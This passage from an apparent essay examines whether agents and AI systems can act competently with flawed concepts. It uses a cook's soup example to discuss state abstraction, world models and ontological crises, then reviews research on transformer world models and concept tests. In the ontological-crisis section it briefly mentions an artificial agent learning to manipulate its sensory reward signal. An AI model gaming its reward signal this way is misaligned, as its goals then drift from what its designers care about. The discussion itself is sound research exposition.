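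| End | Tub in hand | Pour it | Put it back and take another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot soup | Fish | 1 | 0.9 |
| Hot soup | Vegetable | 1 | 0.9 |
| Soup with no animal in it | Fish | 0 | 0.8 |
| Soup with no animal in it | Vegetable | 1 | 0.8 |

The 0.8 arises because she would need two more tubs on average to find vegetable stock. The cook loses nothing by giving the two tubs one label when she wants hot soup, because their values are the same. When she wants a soup with no animal in it, their values differ. Her best rule is still to pour whatever she is holding, since always putting the tub back would never produce any soup, but she can expect only 0.5, compared with 0.9 for someone who could tell the stocks apart.

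Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, worked out in general when merging states loses nothing. A short follow-up by the same three researchers, *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, restates their results for five kinds of abstraction. From strictest to loosest, they require merged states to share

- the reward for each action and its probability of leading to each label
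- the value of each action under every policy
- the value of each action if the agent acts as well as possible afterwards, which is Q\*
- a best action and its value
- a best action.

With any of the first four, a policy that is best for the merged states is also best for the original ones, but with the last it may not be.

It isn't enough for two states to share a best action, because an agent also uses the value of each state to decide which one to reach. Suppose another cook always does best to pour whichever tub of stock she has, but a tub from the pantry makes a soup worth 10 and a tub from the garage makes one worth 2. If she gives both tubs one label, she might value any tub at 6. The garage is nearer, which is worth 1 to her, so she goes there. She then correctly pours the stock, but gets a soup worth 2 instead of 10.

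Two states rarely have exactly the same values. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, proved how much an agent can lose when the condition holds only roughly. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and merged states never differ by more than ε in the value of any action, her loss from any starting state is at most

2ε / (1 − γ)²

The proof has three steps. Merging shifts the apparent value of an action by at most ε/(1 − γ). An agent comparing two actions may overrate one and underrate the other by that much, so she loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) on a single choice. She may make a similar mistake at every later choice, so her discounted losses add up to at most 2ε/(1 − γ)².

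The loss is zero if ε is zero, but the bound rises quickly with ε. With γ at 0.95, the value that Abel and colleagues used in their experiments, the bound is 800ε. No agent can earn more than 20 in total, so the bound guarantees nothing once ε reaches 0.025.

How much agents lose depends on the task. In a simulated grid called Upworld, with ten rows and four columns, the agent earns a reward only for reaching the top. The column doesn't matter, so the agent can merge the 40 states into 10 without losing any reward. In a taxi task with 626 states, the agent earned as much as before until ε passed about 0.025. Its earnings then fell sharply, because it had lost information it needed to deliver the passengers, and only delivery earned a reward. In a randomly generated task with 100 states, earnings fell gradually, since many policies were nearly as good as the best one. Making a soup with no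 animal in it is more like the taxi task, because adding even a little fish stock means failing completely.

Abel and colleagues, however, built their abstractions by first solving the original task, so they already knew which distinctions mattered. The cook can't use this method to check whether her label is harmless, because she would need to distinguish the stocks.

### How wrong a model can be

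An agent may also be wrong about what her actions lead to. Her model consists of her predictions about rewards and next states. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) asked how accurate a model has to be for planning.

To judge a policy, a planner starts with a guess *v* about how good each state is, and uses the model to improve it:

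new value of *s* = expected reward now + γ × expected *v* of the next state

Two models are value equivalent for given sets of policies and guesses if they always produce the same new values from them. A planner that uses only those policies and guesses can use either model, however else the models differ.

Suppose the cook's model predicts that every tub will make hot vegetable soup, when half will actually make hot fish soup. If *v* assigns a value of 1 to any hot soup, her model and the true one produce the same new values, so they are equivalent for that *v*. If *v* assigns a value of 1 only to soups without animal ingredients, her model predicts an average value of 1 for the next state, but the true average is 0.5, so the two models are not equivalent for that *v*.

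Adding policies or guesses can only shrink the set of adequate models. If the planner has to handle every policy and every guess, only the true model is adequate, so a planner who can't represent the true model has no adequate one. However, a model that works for two guesses also works for any weighted sum of them, so adding the sum doesn't shrink the set. For example, a cook whose model is adequate for heat and for saltiness can trade one off against the other in any proportion without learning anything new.

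Grimm and colleagues also prove that when an agent can't represent everything, the model that best fits the observed transitions may not be value equivalent to the true one, even if the agent could have represented a model that was. So a simpler and less accurate model can serve a limited agent's goal better.

The collapse to a single true model depends on testing arbitrary guesses, which makes it less worrying. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) relaxes the test by requiring a model to give the right final value for each policy, but not to get every intermediate update right. Several models can pass this test even when it covers every policy, and any of them is good enough to find the best policy. But those values depend on the rewards, so a model that passes for one goal may fail for another. This fits a later theorem that any agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must have a world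 model.

### Which distinctions a plan needs

In *From Skills to Symbols*, Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018) start from the agent's actions rather than from values. They ask which symbols a robot needs for planning. A symbol here is a name for a set of states, such as all the states in which a door is open.

In one example, a robot has to fetch a key and open a lock. It can already approach the key, pick it up, approach the lock and use the key. With these skills, it needs only four yes-or-no symbols, however large the room is: whether it is near the key, whether it is next to the lock, whether it is holding the key, and whether the lock is open.

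Their general result comes from asking how an agent could be certain that a plan will work:

1. The agent starts in some state within a set *Z*.
2. She can be sure of performing the first action only if she could perform it in every state in *Z*.
3. The states that might result from that action form its image.
4. She can be sure of performing the second action only if she could perform it in every state in that image, and so on through the plan.

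Konidaris and colleagues treat reaching the goal as a final action that the agent can perform only in a goal state. An agent can therefore check any plan if she can represent the conditions for each action and work out the action's image, the set of states it could lead to. She needs both abilities, because any correct check would have to test exactly the same conditions.

This check doesn't require the cook who wants hot soup to distinguish the two stocks. She can pour and heat either one, and either soup meets her goal. If she wants a soup with no animal in it, only the condition for meeting her goal changes, but she now has to distinguish the stocks.

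The result applies to agents who need to check any plan they might form. A cook who always follows one recipe needs far fewer concepts. The result also concerns whether a plan is certain to succeed, though Konidaris and colleagues extend it to plans that only probably succeed by replacing sets of states with probability distributions over states.

### When the error is in the goal

These results are about whether an agent's picture of the world serves a given end. But the fourth host's error is in her concept of the end itself. She counts fish soup as having "no animal in it", so her plan passes every check she can make.

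De Blanc (2011) discusses a related problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. Suppose an artificial agent has learned classical physics, and its goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects. Its new model, or ontology, might not include atoms. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, since the agent can't pursue its goal until it translates the goal into the new model.

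A programmer could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of what the agent senses, because its possible sensations don't change when it adopts a new theory. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because programmers care about what happens in the world. A sensory signal is only a proxy for that, and the agent might learn to manipulate the signal.

De Blanc proposes matching each state in the new model with one or more states in the old one, and giving the new state their average value. A good match lets each model predict what will happen in the other, including what the agent will sense. In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that there are five cells. His program matched the ends of the new corridor with the ends of the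 old one, and matched the new middle cell about equally with the two old inner cells. The agent's goal was still to stand at the right-hand end.

De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. It would also give the wrong answer for the fourth host. Learning that fish are animals doesn't change how she expects any soup to look, smell or taste, so the method matches fish soup to itself and keeps her old value of 10. But if she was cooking for a vegetarian, she never wanted fish soup, and she needs to revise that value. The method suits an agent that judged its old situations correctly and has to carry those judgements into a new model. Someone who misapplied the concepts in her goal has to ask why she had the goal, or ask other people what the concepts cover.

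### Treating a thermostat as a valve

Many people manage to use a device they misunderstand. In *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, Kempton (1986) compared two views of the household thermostat. In the feedback theory, which engineers accept as roughly right, the thermostat switches the furnace on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough, and the furnace runs at the same rate whenever it is on. In the valve theory, the thermostat works like a tap or an accelerator pedal, so a higher setting makes heat come out faster.

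By Sawyer's test, a valve theorist has a bad theory of thermostats rather than an incomplete grasp of the concept, since she can pick out thermostats as well as anyone. Still, she plans with a wrong idea of what kind of device a thermostat is, so her case helps to show when a plan based on such an error can still succeed.

Kempton interviewed 30 Michigan households about energy in general, and then 12 people in more detail about heating. Two of the 12 held the whole valve theory and at least three held part of it. In one of two other surveys he cites, 62% of residents of 38 new houses in Wales thought that turning the thermostat all the way up would warm a cold house faster. In the other, between 24% and 46% of 43 students in Cambridge, Massachusetts, would have set the thermostat above the temperature they wanted, depending on which questions they had answered beforehand. Kempton estimated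 that 25% to 50% of Americans use at least part of the valve theory.

The valve theory of thermostats leads people to some good decisions. A valve theorist expects a higher setting to burn more fuel, and it does, although the real reason is that a warmer house loses more heat through its walls. She turns the thermostat up in cold weather, which helps in many houses because the outlying rooms cool down. She also turns it up high when she comes home to a cold house. This doesn't make the furnace work any faster, but her clothes and the walls are still cold when the air reaches its usual temperature, so warmer air makes her more comfortable for a while.

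The main drawbacks are the extra adjustments and the fuel wasted if she forgets to turn the heat back down. Automatic devices recorded thermostat settings every hour for two years in 26 houses in New Jersey. One household mostly changed the setting around bedtime and meals, or when people came and went. Another changed it at least hourly whenever someone seemed to be awake. Kempton suggests that the second household held the valve theory, but he couldn't interview either household, and he allows that members of the second might instead have disagreed about how warm the house should be.

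Kempton concludes that the two theories make about the same number of useful predictions. This overrates the valve theory, because someone who holds the feedback theory can also turn the heat up when she comes in cold or notices that the back bedroom is chilly. Kempton compared what the theories imply but didn't measure whether valve theorists were more comfortable or burned less fuel. His evidence better supports the weaker claim that people who mistake a thermostat for a valve can usually keep warm.

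### Faster wheels without better theories

Valve theorists use a device that someone else designed. Maxime Derex and colleagues tested whether people could improve a device without understanding it (*Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*, 2019). Participants slid four weights along the spokes of a wheel to make it roll down a sloping track as fast as possible. Two factors affected its speed. Weights close to the hub make the wheel easier to turn, and an uneven arrangement can give it a faster start.

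Each participant had five attempts and learned the wheel's speed after each one. The participants formed chains of five, and everyone after the first saw the previous person's last two wheels and their speeds. To test their understanding, the researchers asked them to predict which of two wheels would go faster. The wheels became faster along the chains, but the participants' understanding did not improve.

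In *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture* (2021), François Osiurak and colleagues disputed this conclusion. They repeated part of the experiment and found that people's understanding improved along with the wheels. The original design also gives reason for doubt. Participants used their ideas about what made a wheel fast to decide what to try next, and someone may reason well about the wheel in front of her while scoring badly on a test about other wheels. The two experiments do not settle whether people could have improved the wheel without any causal reasoning. It is more plausible that partial theories were enough, because people could see how fast each wheel went and copy the better of two designs.

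### Calculus with inconsistent infinitesimals

Early calculus is a more extreme case, since its central concept seemed to contradict itself. To find how fast *x*² grows as *x* increases, mathematicians compared its value at *x* with its value at *x* + *o*, where *o* is an infinitely small number:

((*x* + *o*)² − *x*²) / *o* = (2*xo* + *o*²) / *o* = 2*x* + *o*

They then dropped the *o* and got 2*x*, which is correct. But dropping *o* seems to require that it be zero, and they couldn't have divided by it if it were. The philosopher George Berkeley attacked this reasoning in *The Analyst* (1734), mocking such quantities as "the ghosts of departed quantities".

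Anyone who used both assumptions freely could prove anything. If *o* is zero, then *o* × 1 = *o* × 2. If *o* isn't zero, she can divide both sides by it and conclude that 1 = 2. Mathematicians never did this, and Bryson Brown and Graham Priest offer an explanation in *Chunk and Permeate* (2004). They divide the reasoning into two parts, or chunks, each of which is consistent:

1. In the first chunk, *o* isn't zero. Here the mathematician does the algebra and concludes that the rate of growth is 2*x* + *o*.
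2. She carries only this conclusion into the second chunk. The assumption that *o* isn't zero stays behind.
3. In the second chunk, *o* is zero, so the rate of growth is 2*x*.

Restricting what may pass between the chunks keeps the contradiction harmless. Tasting the soup similarly protects the cook from his faulty principle about grains of salt.

Early mathematicians may not have believed a contradiction. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, one of the inventors of calculus, sometimes described infinitely small quantities as useful fictions. Brown and Priest's account applies either way, because it describes which inferences people were willing to make, not what they believed about *o*. In the 1960s, Abraham Robinson developed a consistent theory of infinitely small numbers. In his theory, the last step is to take the ordinary number closest to 2*x* + *o*, rather than to set *o* to zero. Perhaps the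 early mathematicians had a workable concept that they described badly.

### How the protections fail

Some people in these cases were partly protected from their errors because their ends didn't depend on the distinction they had missed. Others had feedback, familiar surroundings or reliable procedures, which kept their choices effective without correcting their concepts.

Feedback helps only if it bears on the end. The fourth host can taste whether the soup needs salt, but not whether it contains anything from an animal, and a guest who doesn't know what stock she used can't tell her either. One of Kempton's informants had a husband who held the feedback theory, the more accurate of the two. He insisted that turning the heat down at night saved nothing, because reheating the house from 55 to 65 degrees Fahrenheit would burn more fuel than leaving it at 65. He was wrong, but he couldn't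 have learned this from an ordinary fuel bill, which doesn't show what he would have spent under the other policy.

An agent who treats different situations as the same can be misled even by relevant feedback. Walsh and colleagues report that an agent who learns from rewards will find a best policy if the states it merges share the value of every action. If they share only a best action, the agent can settle on a worse policy. The cook who gives pantry and garage tubs one label has this problem. Each soup changes her opinion of tubs in general, so she may never learn to walk to the pantry, however many soups she makes.

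A narrow range of ends protects an agent only until she acquires a new end. *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* describes abstractions with guarantees that hold over a given distribution of tasks. In a similar approach by Walsh and colleagues, an agent learns which features mattered in a sample of tasks and ignores the others in later tasks. They warn that the agent may ignore something important if the sample was small or the new task is rare. For a cook who has always served people who eat anything, the first vegetarian guest is such a task. She could not have learned of the problem from her past success, because the difference between her stocks had never mattered before.

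An error that is harmless in one setting can also cause problems in another. In *When mental models grow (c)old*, Bremer gives the example of someone who pushes an automatic revolving door to speed it up and triggers the safety mechanism, which stops the door. She thinks something similar happens when people with old ideas about thermostats get automated heating. In a study she describes, researchers gave 14 people imaginary situations. When the system turned off the heating because demand on the energy network was high, seven wanted to override it by raising the temperature, changing the schedule or switching to manual control. When it warmed a room ahead of schedule, nine tried to lower the target temperature.

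Some of these people may have understood the system and just not wanted to be cold. Better evidence comes from an experiment by Revell and Stanton, also reported by Bremer, with 20 matched pairs. One person in each pair controlled simulated heating with an ordinary interface, and the other used an interface designed to show how the system worked. People with the second interface completed more tasks and understood the controls better. *Case studies of mental models in home heat control* also found that British householders had distinct and inaccurate ideas of how their heating worked, so there may be plenty of room for such improvements.

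People who inherit a procedure benefit from earlier people's successes, but they can also inherit their blind spots. In a second version of the wheel experiment, participants could pass on a written theory as well as their last two wheels. The theories were mostly simple and about a single factor, and the wheels improved no faster than before. People who inherited a theory explored a narrower range of wheels, and the theory tended to limit what they understood.

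Mathematicians reached the limits of an inherited procedure in the 1820s, when they treated infinite sums too much like finite ones. Adding finitely many continuous functions, whose graphs have no jumps, always gives another continuous function. In 1821 Augustin-Louis Cauchy claimed that the same was true of infinite sums that converge. Five years later, the Norwegian mathematician Niels Henrik Abel pointed out an exception:

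sin *x* − ½ sin 2*x* + ⅓ sin 3*x* − …

Every term is a smooth wave, but the sum climbs steadily towards π/2 as *x* approaches π, and then jumps to −π/2. On the usual reading of Cauchy's claim, mathematicians could repair it only by distinguishing two kinds of convergence that he had treated as one, not by using the old procedures more carefully.

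## Do competence and understanding come apart in AI systems?

Cauchy's claim about infinite sums caused no trouble until someone applied it to a sum for which it was false. An AI system can likewise do well on familiar tasks even though its concepts are flawed. Researchers can test such a system more thoroughly than they could test a cook, because they can ask it thousands of questions, change its surroundings at will, and alter the numbers inside it while it runs.

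Most of the systems in these tests are transformers, a kind of neural network that learns to predict the next item in a sequence. Large language models such as GPT-4o learn from text. Other transformers learn from street directions or the positions of planets.

### Right definitions, wrong examples

A person who can define a haiku can usually recognise one too. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked whether this is true of language models. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then filled a gap in such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the words rhymed, it correctly said they didn't.

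They call this Potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of that name, and define it as follows:

1. An interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that marks each relevant piece of text, such as a definition or an example, as valid or invalid. One interpretation, *f*\*, is correct.
2. People misinterpret a concept in only a few of the possible ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way.
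3. A keystone is a minimal set of questions that a person can answer correctly only if her interpretation is *f*\*.
4. A model has Potemkin understanding if it answers a keystone correctly but its interpretation isn't *f*\*.

An exam made up of keystones is a good test for people, but it works for language models only if they misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do.

Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones. They tested seven models, all released by early 2025, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Even after defining a concept correctly, they misclassified about 28% of examples. They also failed about 40% of the time both when asked to produce an example to specification and when asked to edit one so that it did or didn't fit the concept.

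The published classification figure is 0.55 because the researchers doubled the error rate so that guessing would score 1. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical forum post, complains that this inflates the numbers, and halves all three rates to undo it. But the researchers report doubling only the classification rate, so the other two should stay at 40%.

The post's other objections are stronger. People also memorise definitions they can't apply, and the researchers didn't give people the same tasks, so nobody knows how large the gap would be for them. Some of the answers counted as right are debatable. The examples of psychological biases came from 40 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the researchers hired behavioural scientists to decide which biases the posts showed.

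Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated the further worry that one definition is too little to count as a keystone. They simulated longer keystones that also required several correct classifications, and found that models that passed did only modestly better on later questions. However, they counted a model as understanding a concept only if it answered ten further questions correctly. A model that was right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would meet this standard for only about 60% of concepts.

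In another test, they asked a model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked in a separate query whether its answer was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time. o3-mini, which works through a problem before answering, did so under 2% of the time. A model could instead be consistently wrong about a concept, as the fourth host is about fish. One sentence from a guest would correct her. It is less clear what one could tell a system that already gives the right definition but applies it only some of the time. Such a system is closer to the inert host, who accepts that fish are animals but draws no conclusion from it.

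In a third test, each model wrote new questions related to one it had answered correctly, answered them, and then graded its own answers. The grades conflicted with the model's own answers about 31% of the time, and o3-mini did no better than average. One Claude model wrote a question asking how two people are related if the father's grandfather of one and the mother's grandfather of the other were brothers. It correctly answered "third cousins", then marked the answer wrong. A wedding guest who understands what a cousin is could make the same mistake by miscounting generations. Such disagreements prove that a model made an error somewhere, but many of the errors may be more like the chess organiser's than the fourth host's.

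The first two tests still give good evidence that, for models of that period, a correct definition was a poor predictor of correct use. They don't show that the models lacked the concepts, because having a concept seems to require being mostly right about it, not always right. We also can't assume the rates apply to later models, especially since self-contradiction varied so much between models of the same period.

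### Finding the shortest route

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether the ability to find shortest routes shows knowledge of the streets. They trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, using a street network with 4,580 intersections. The directions for each ride gave the start, the destination and every turn in between. One model learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after the researchers altered street lengths to mimic traffic, and a third from routes that wandered at random.

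For starts and destinations it hadn't seen paired in training, the first model found the shortest route 97% of the time. Each model's top-ranked turn was also almost always legal. But Vafa and colleagues show that legal moves are weak evidence that a model has learned a map. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, a program that picks columns at random without tracking the board will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

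They therefore used two stricter tests. If two routes lead to the same intersection, the model should allow the same onward routes after both. If they lead to different intersections, it should find the onward routes possible from one but not the other. The shortest-route model scored 0.10 on the first test, where a true map scores 1, and found only 20% of the distinguishing routes on the second. The random-route model scored 0.50 on the first and was almost perfect on the second.

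The researchers also drew the street map that best fitted the random-route model's directions. The map had streets running in physically impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Occasional slips wouldn't explain this, because when the researchers added random errors to true routes at the same rate, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan.

Detours had a large effect. At each step, with a fixed probability, the researchers replaced the model's turn with a random legal one from which the destination could still be reached. The table gives the share of routes that were valid.

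| Model learned from | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest routes with altered lengths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random routes | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

Ordinary tasks would not have revealed the problem with the shortest-route model, just as cooking only for people who eat anything would not have revealed the cook's.

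Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models, including GPT-4. GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle whose clues settled the answer. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it usually allowed different further clues after each, even though the same ones were possible in both cases.

### A good map and a lost driver

A driver with a perfect map can still take a wrong turn if she is mistaken about where she is. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found that the random-route model goes wrong in the same way. They looked inside it for a distinct pattern of activity for each intersection. For 99.6% of intersections, they could use these patterns to detect the taxi's presence at least 90% of the time.

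A pattern that researchers can read might play no part in what a model does, so they also altered the patterns:

1. They gave the model a route to an intersection one turn from the destination.
2. They replaced the pattern for that intersection with the pattern for another, which was also one turn from the destination but in a different direction.
3. They checked which turn the model chose next.

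In 200 trials, the model chose the turn that suited the substituted intersection 93% of the time. When Beckmann and colleagues substituted a random intersection's pattern instead, the figure was 8%. The model also represents streets. They could read off the correct next intersection 89% of the time, given an intersection and a legal turn. A separate signal, which they call a goal compass, encodes the direction of the destination. Without this signal, the model still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

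The errors come from how the model stores its map. It packs thousands of intersections into a small part of its internal space, so their patterns overlap. Training almost never included long rides that were still far from their destination. On such rides, the signal for the taxi's true position weakens, and another intersection's pattern can take over. The model may then choose a turn that is legal at that other intersection but not where the taxi is. In tests on longer rides, with destinations typically 32 turns away rather than 9 as in training, the model reached 81% of destinations and made an illegal turn on 8.5% of rides.

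Strengthening the signal for the true position raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%. Many mistakes about position are harmless even without this change. Intersections with the same legal turns have similar patterns, and this abstraction limits the harm from errors because confusing two such intersections often leaves the next turn legal.

So the random-route model is more like the misinformed host, who is wrong about which tub she has picked up, than like the fourth host. We couldn't have learned this from its directions alone, just as we couldn't tell from the menu which of the two women was cooking. Strengthening the signal only partly repaired the model. In a test with adversarial detours, which forced the turn the model ranked lowest, success rose from 63.1% to 71.9%.

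The same explanation doesn't apply to the shortest-route model. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read its position at only 13% of intersections, and could predict the next intersection from its activity only 24% of the time. Vafa and colleagues had recovered its position in 91% of cases using a different method, so it may track its position in a form that the later test misses. It has a goal compass, but it failed every ride in the detour test. It seems to find excellent routes using good information about the direction of its goal and patchy information about the streets, which makes it the clearest case here of competence without an accurate map.

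### Predicting orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would be because he had found that their orbits are ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that pulls each planet towards the sun. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that can predict the planets' positions will also learn the force that explains their orbits.

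They trained one on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and it predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet instead of its position. They reasoned that a system that already used Newton's laws should need few examples, but this one predicted the forces poorly.

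To see what law the forces followed, they ran a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. For a comparison system that received the true masses, velocities and relative positions, the program found Newton's law every time.

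The comparison is a little unfair because Newton's formula includes the planet's mass, which has hardly any effect on the planet's path around a much heavier sun. A record of positions therefore contains little information about that mass. This can't be the whole explanation, because three of the five formulas leave out distance, which can be worked out from the positions.

It is also doubtful that the model misunderstood anything it needed. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was an ellipse, and a model can predict the rest of an ellipse without any concept of force. On this reading, the model, like the cook who has never heard of gluten, lacks a concept that its usual task doesn't require, and the lack shows only when the task changes.

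Vafa and colleagues found a related pattern with Othello, a board game played with discs on a grid. They trained a model to predict legal moves, then trained it further to reconstruct the board. It often got the board wrong in ways that left the same moves legal, as if it had kept only what it needed for the original task. Models that kept more of the board's structure also did better on new questions, such as which colour has more discs.

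*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) traces the orbit model's failure to its design. The researchers had divided space into small cells, 7,000 along each axis, and the transformer treated neighbouring cells as unrelated symbols until it learned otherwise. Small errors also built up as it predicted one position after another. The paper proposes three changes to help a transformer learn Newton's laws, including remedies for both problems. If the changes work as intended, the orbit study is evidence about one way of building a predictor, and good prediction might lead to better concepts in a system with a different design.

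### What a flexible agent must contain

However, a theorem in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) seems to imply that competence requires understanding. The paper proves that any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals must contain an accurate world model, which gives the probability of each next state when the agent takes a given action in a given state.

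The theorem makes these assumptions about the agent's surroundings and its behaviour:

- There are finitely many states, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The probabilities of moving between states don't change over time.
- There are at least two actions to choose from.
- The agent can observe the state fully, and doesn't choose its actions at random.

A goal here can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as fetching a key and then opening a door, or a choice between such sequences. Its depth *n* is the largest number of sub-goals in any one sequence. The agent must also be competent, meaning that for every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

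The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals and observing which option it goes for. A simplified version uses the freezer with two kinds of stock. Suppose that a proportion *P* of the tubs hold fish stock, and that someone who doesn't know *P* wants to learn it by watching an agent:

1. He gives the agent a goal it can reach in two ways. It can press a left-hand button and then draw at most *k* tubs of fish stock in *n* draws, or press a right-hand button and then draw more than *k*.
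2. A competent agent will press the button for whichever result is likelier.
3. He repeats this with different values of *k*. When *k* is low the agent presses the right-hand button, and when *k* is high it presses the left.
4. The value at which it switches is close to *nP*, so dividing that value by *n* gives an estimate of *P*.

Richens and colleagues show how to estimate every probability in the agent's surroundings from its choices. If P̂ is the estimate of a true probability *P*, then

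|P̂ − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose *P* is 0.5 and δ is 0.1. The estimate could be wrong by up to 0.24 at a depth of 11, but by no more than 0.075 at a depth of 101. Even for an agent with only a tenth of the best possible chance of success (δ = 0.9), the estimate is within about 0.07 of the true probability if the depth is 1,001. But if *P* is 0.001, the bound at a depth of 101 with δ at 0.1 is nearly 0.005, almost five times the probability itself. So an agent could meet the theorem's standard and still be badly wrong about how often a rare event happens.

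At a depth of 1, the formula divides by zero and guarantees nothing. Richens and colleagues prove separately that an agent can be perfect at goals that depend only on what happens immediately after its first action without containing any information about how likely the outcomes are. Suppose an agent wants fish stock on the next draw and can choose between two freezers. Its choice shows at most that one freezer is more likely to supply the stock, and the probability for either could still be anywhere from 0 to 1.

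The range of goals matters as well as their depth, although the proof needs competence at only a small set of well-chosen goals. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as they did well on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, for which the estimates are less precise, and to agents that can't observe everything. But if every state looks the same to an agent, its best strategy may not depend on the probabilities, and in that case nobody can recover them from its behaviour.

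### Why the taxi models don't refute the theorem

The shortest-route model is highly competent and seems to lack an accurate map, but it isn't competent in the theorem's sense. Its training gave it only the goal of getting from a start to a single destination, which has depth 1 however many turns it takes. A driver who could also go first to the library and then to the station, or choose whichever of two such trips was possible, would need to know what happens when she turns off her usual routes. The detour results suggest that the model couldn't do this.

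In Manhattan, a given turn at a given intersection always leads to the same place, so every probability is 0 or 1 and the right-hand side of the formula is zero. An agent that met the theorem's conditions for goals of depth 2 would therefore have to contain an error-free street map. A model with a faulty map must fail at some of those goals, which fits the table of detours.

The random-route model is also consistent with the theorem. It handled detours far better, and it had a good map. It still isn't fully competent, but the theorem allows an agent to fail at some goals and still have a world model. Richens and colleagues point out that such an agent might plan badly with the model it has. The theorem doesn't apply to the orbit model, because that model predicts positions and takes no actions.

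This agreement supports the idea that flexible agents need accurate models, but it comes from a few transformers in one simulated city. The theorem's assumptions rarely hold exactly outside such settings, because real kitchens and streets change and no one observes everything in them. Success on long tasks is therefore stronger evidence of an accurate world model when the tasks require an agent to pursue many different outcomes than when one routine would complete them all.

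An accurate world model would not rule out every conceptual error either. The fourth host could predict exactly what each ingredient will do to her soup and still count fish soup as having no animal in it. The theorem avoids such cases by stating goals in a formal language and counting an agent as competent only if it achieves them. If the host is asked for a soup with no animal in it, she fails, so she isn't competent at that goal. But if none of her instructions depends on whether fish are animals, she can be competent at all of them, and the theorem will not reveal her mistake.

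### Learning a new rule from three examples

Another way to test understanding is to have a system work out a rule it has never seen. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) does this with coloured grids. A solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out how the first in each pair becomes the second, and applies the same change to a new grid. According to *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), models that reason before answering had already outperformed people on ARC tasks, but it remained unclear whether they used the rules the designers intended. Suppose the rule is to remove the largest shape, and the largest shape in every example happens to be red. A solver that removes the red shape will get those examples right but will fail on a grid where the largest shape is blue.

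Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, made such shortcuts easier to detect. They generated 1,600 new tasks, 100 for each of 16 concepts such as "inside and outside", "count" and "same and different". Each task has three examples and ten test grids, and an answer counts only if every cell is correct. The most accurate model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the test grids, but every model solved all ten grids in fewer than 24% of the tasks.

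Those two figures are less damning than they can look. If a model with 63.5% accuracy made its mistakes at random, it would solve all ten grids in only about 1% of tasks. A result of about 24% suggests that models often find a rule that works for every grid, while getting other rules partly right or missing them entirely. A partly right result could come from a shortcut or from applying the right rule carelessly, and the score doesn't show which. Accuracy also depended heavily on the concept. Qwen3.5-27B solved 83% of the grids for "center" but only 33% for "count".

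Mondorf and colleagues tested only models whose weights anyone can download, partly so that others could repeat the work. The models' scores therefore don't show how well the strongest commercial systems would do, and even a higher score wouldn't establish which rule a system had used.

They also looked inside the models, as Beckmann and colleagues did. The internal patterns for different tasks formed clear groups, mostly according to what happens to the objects, such as moving, removing or recolouring them. Tasks about "inside and outside" didn't form a group of their own. The models may still be able to tell inside from outside, since they solved many grids that depend on the difference. But the grouping suggests that they organise the tasks differently from the people who designed them, so the concept a task was meant to test may not be the one a model relies on to solve it.

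## How to judge the goals and errors of an artificial agent

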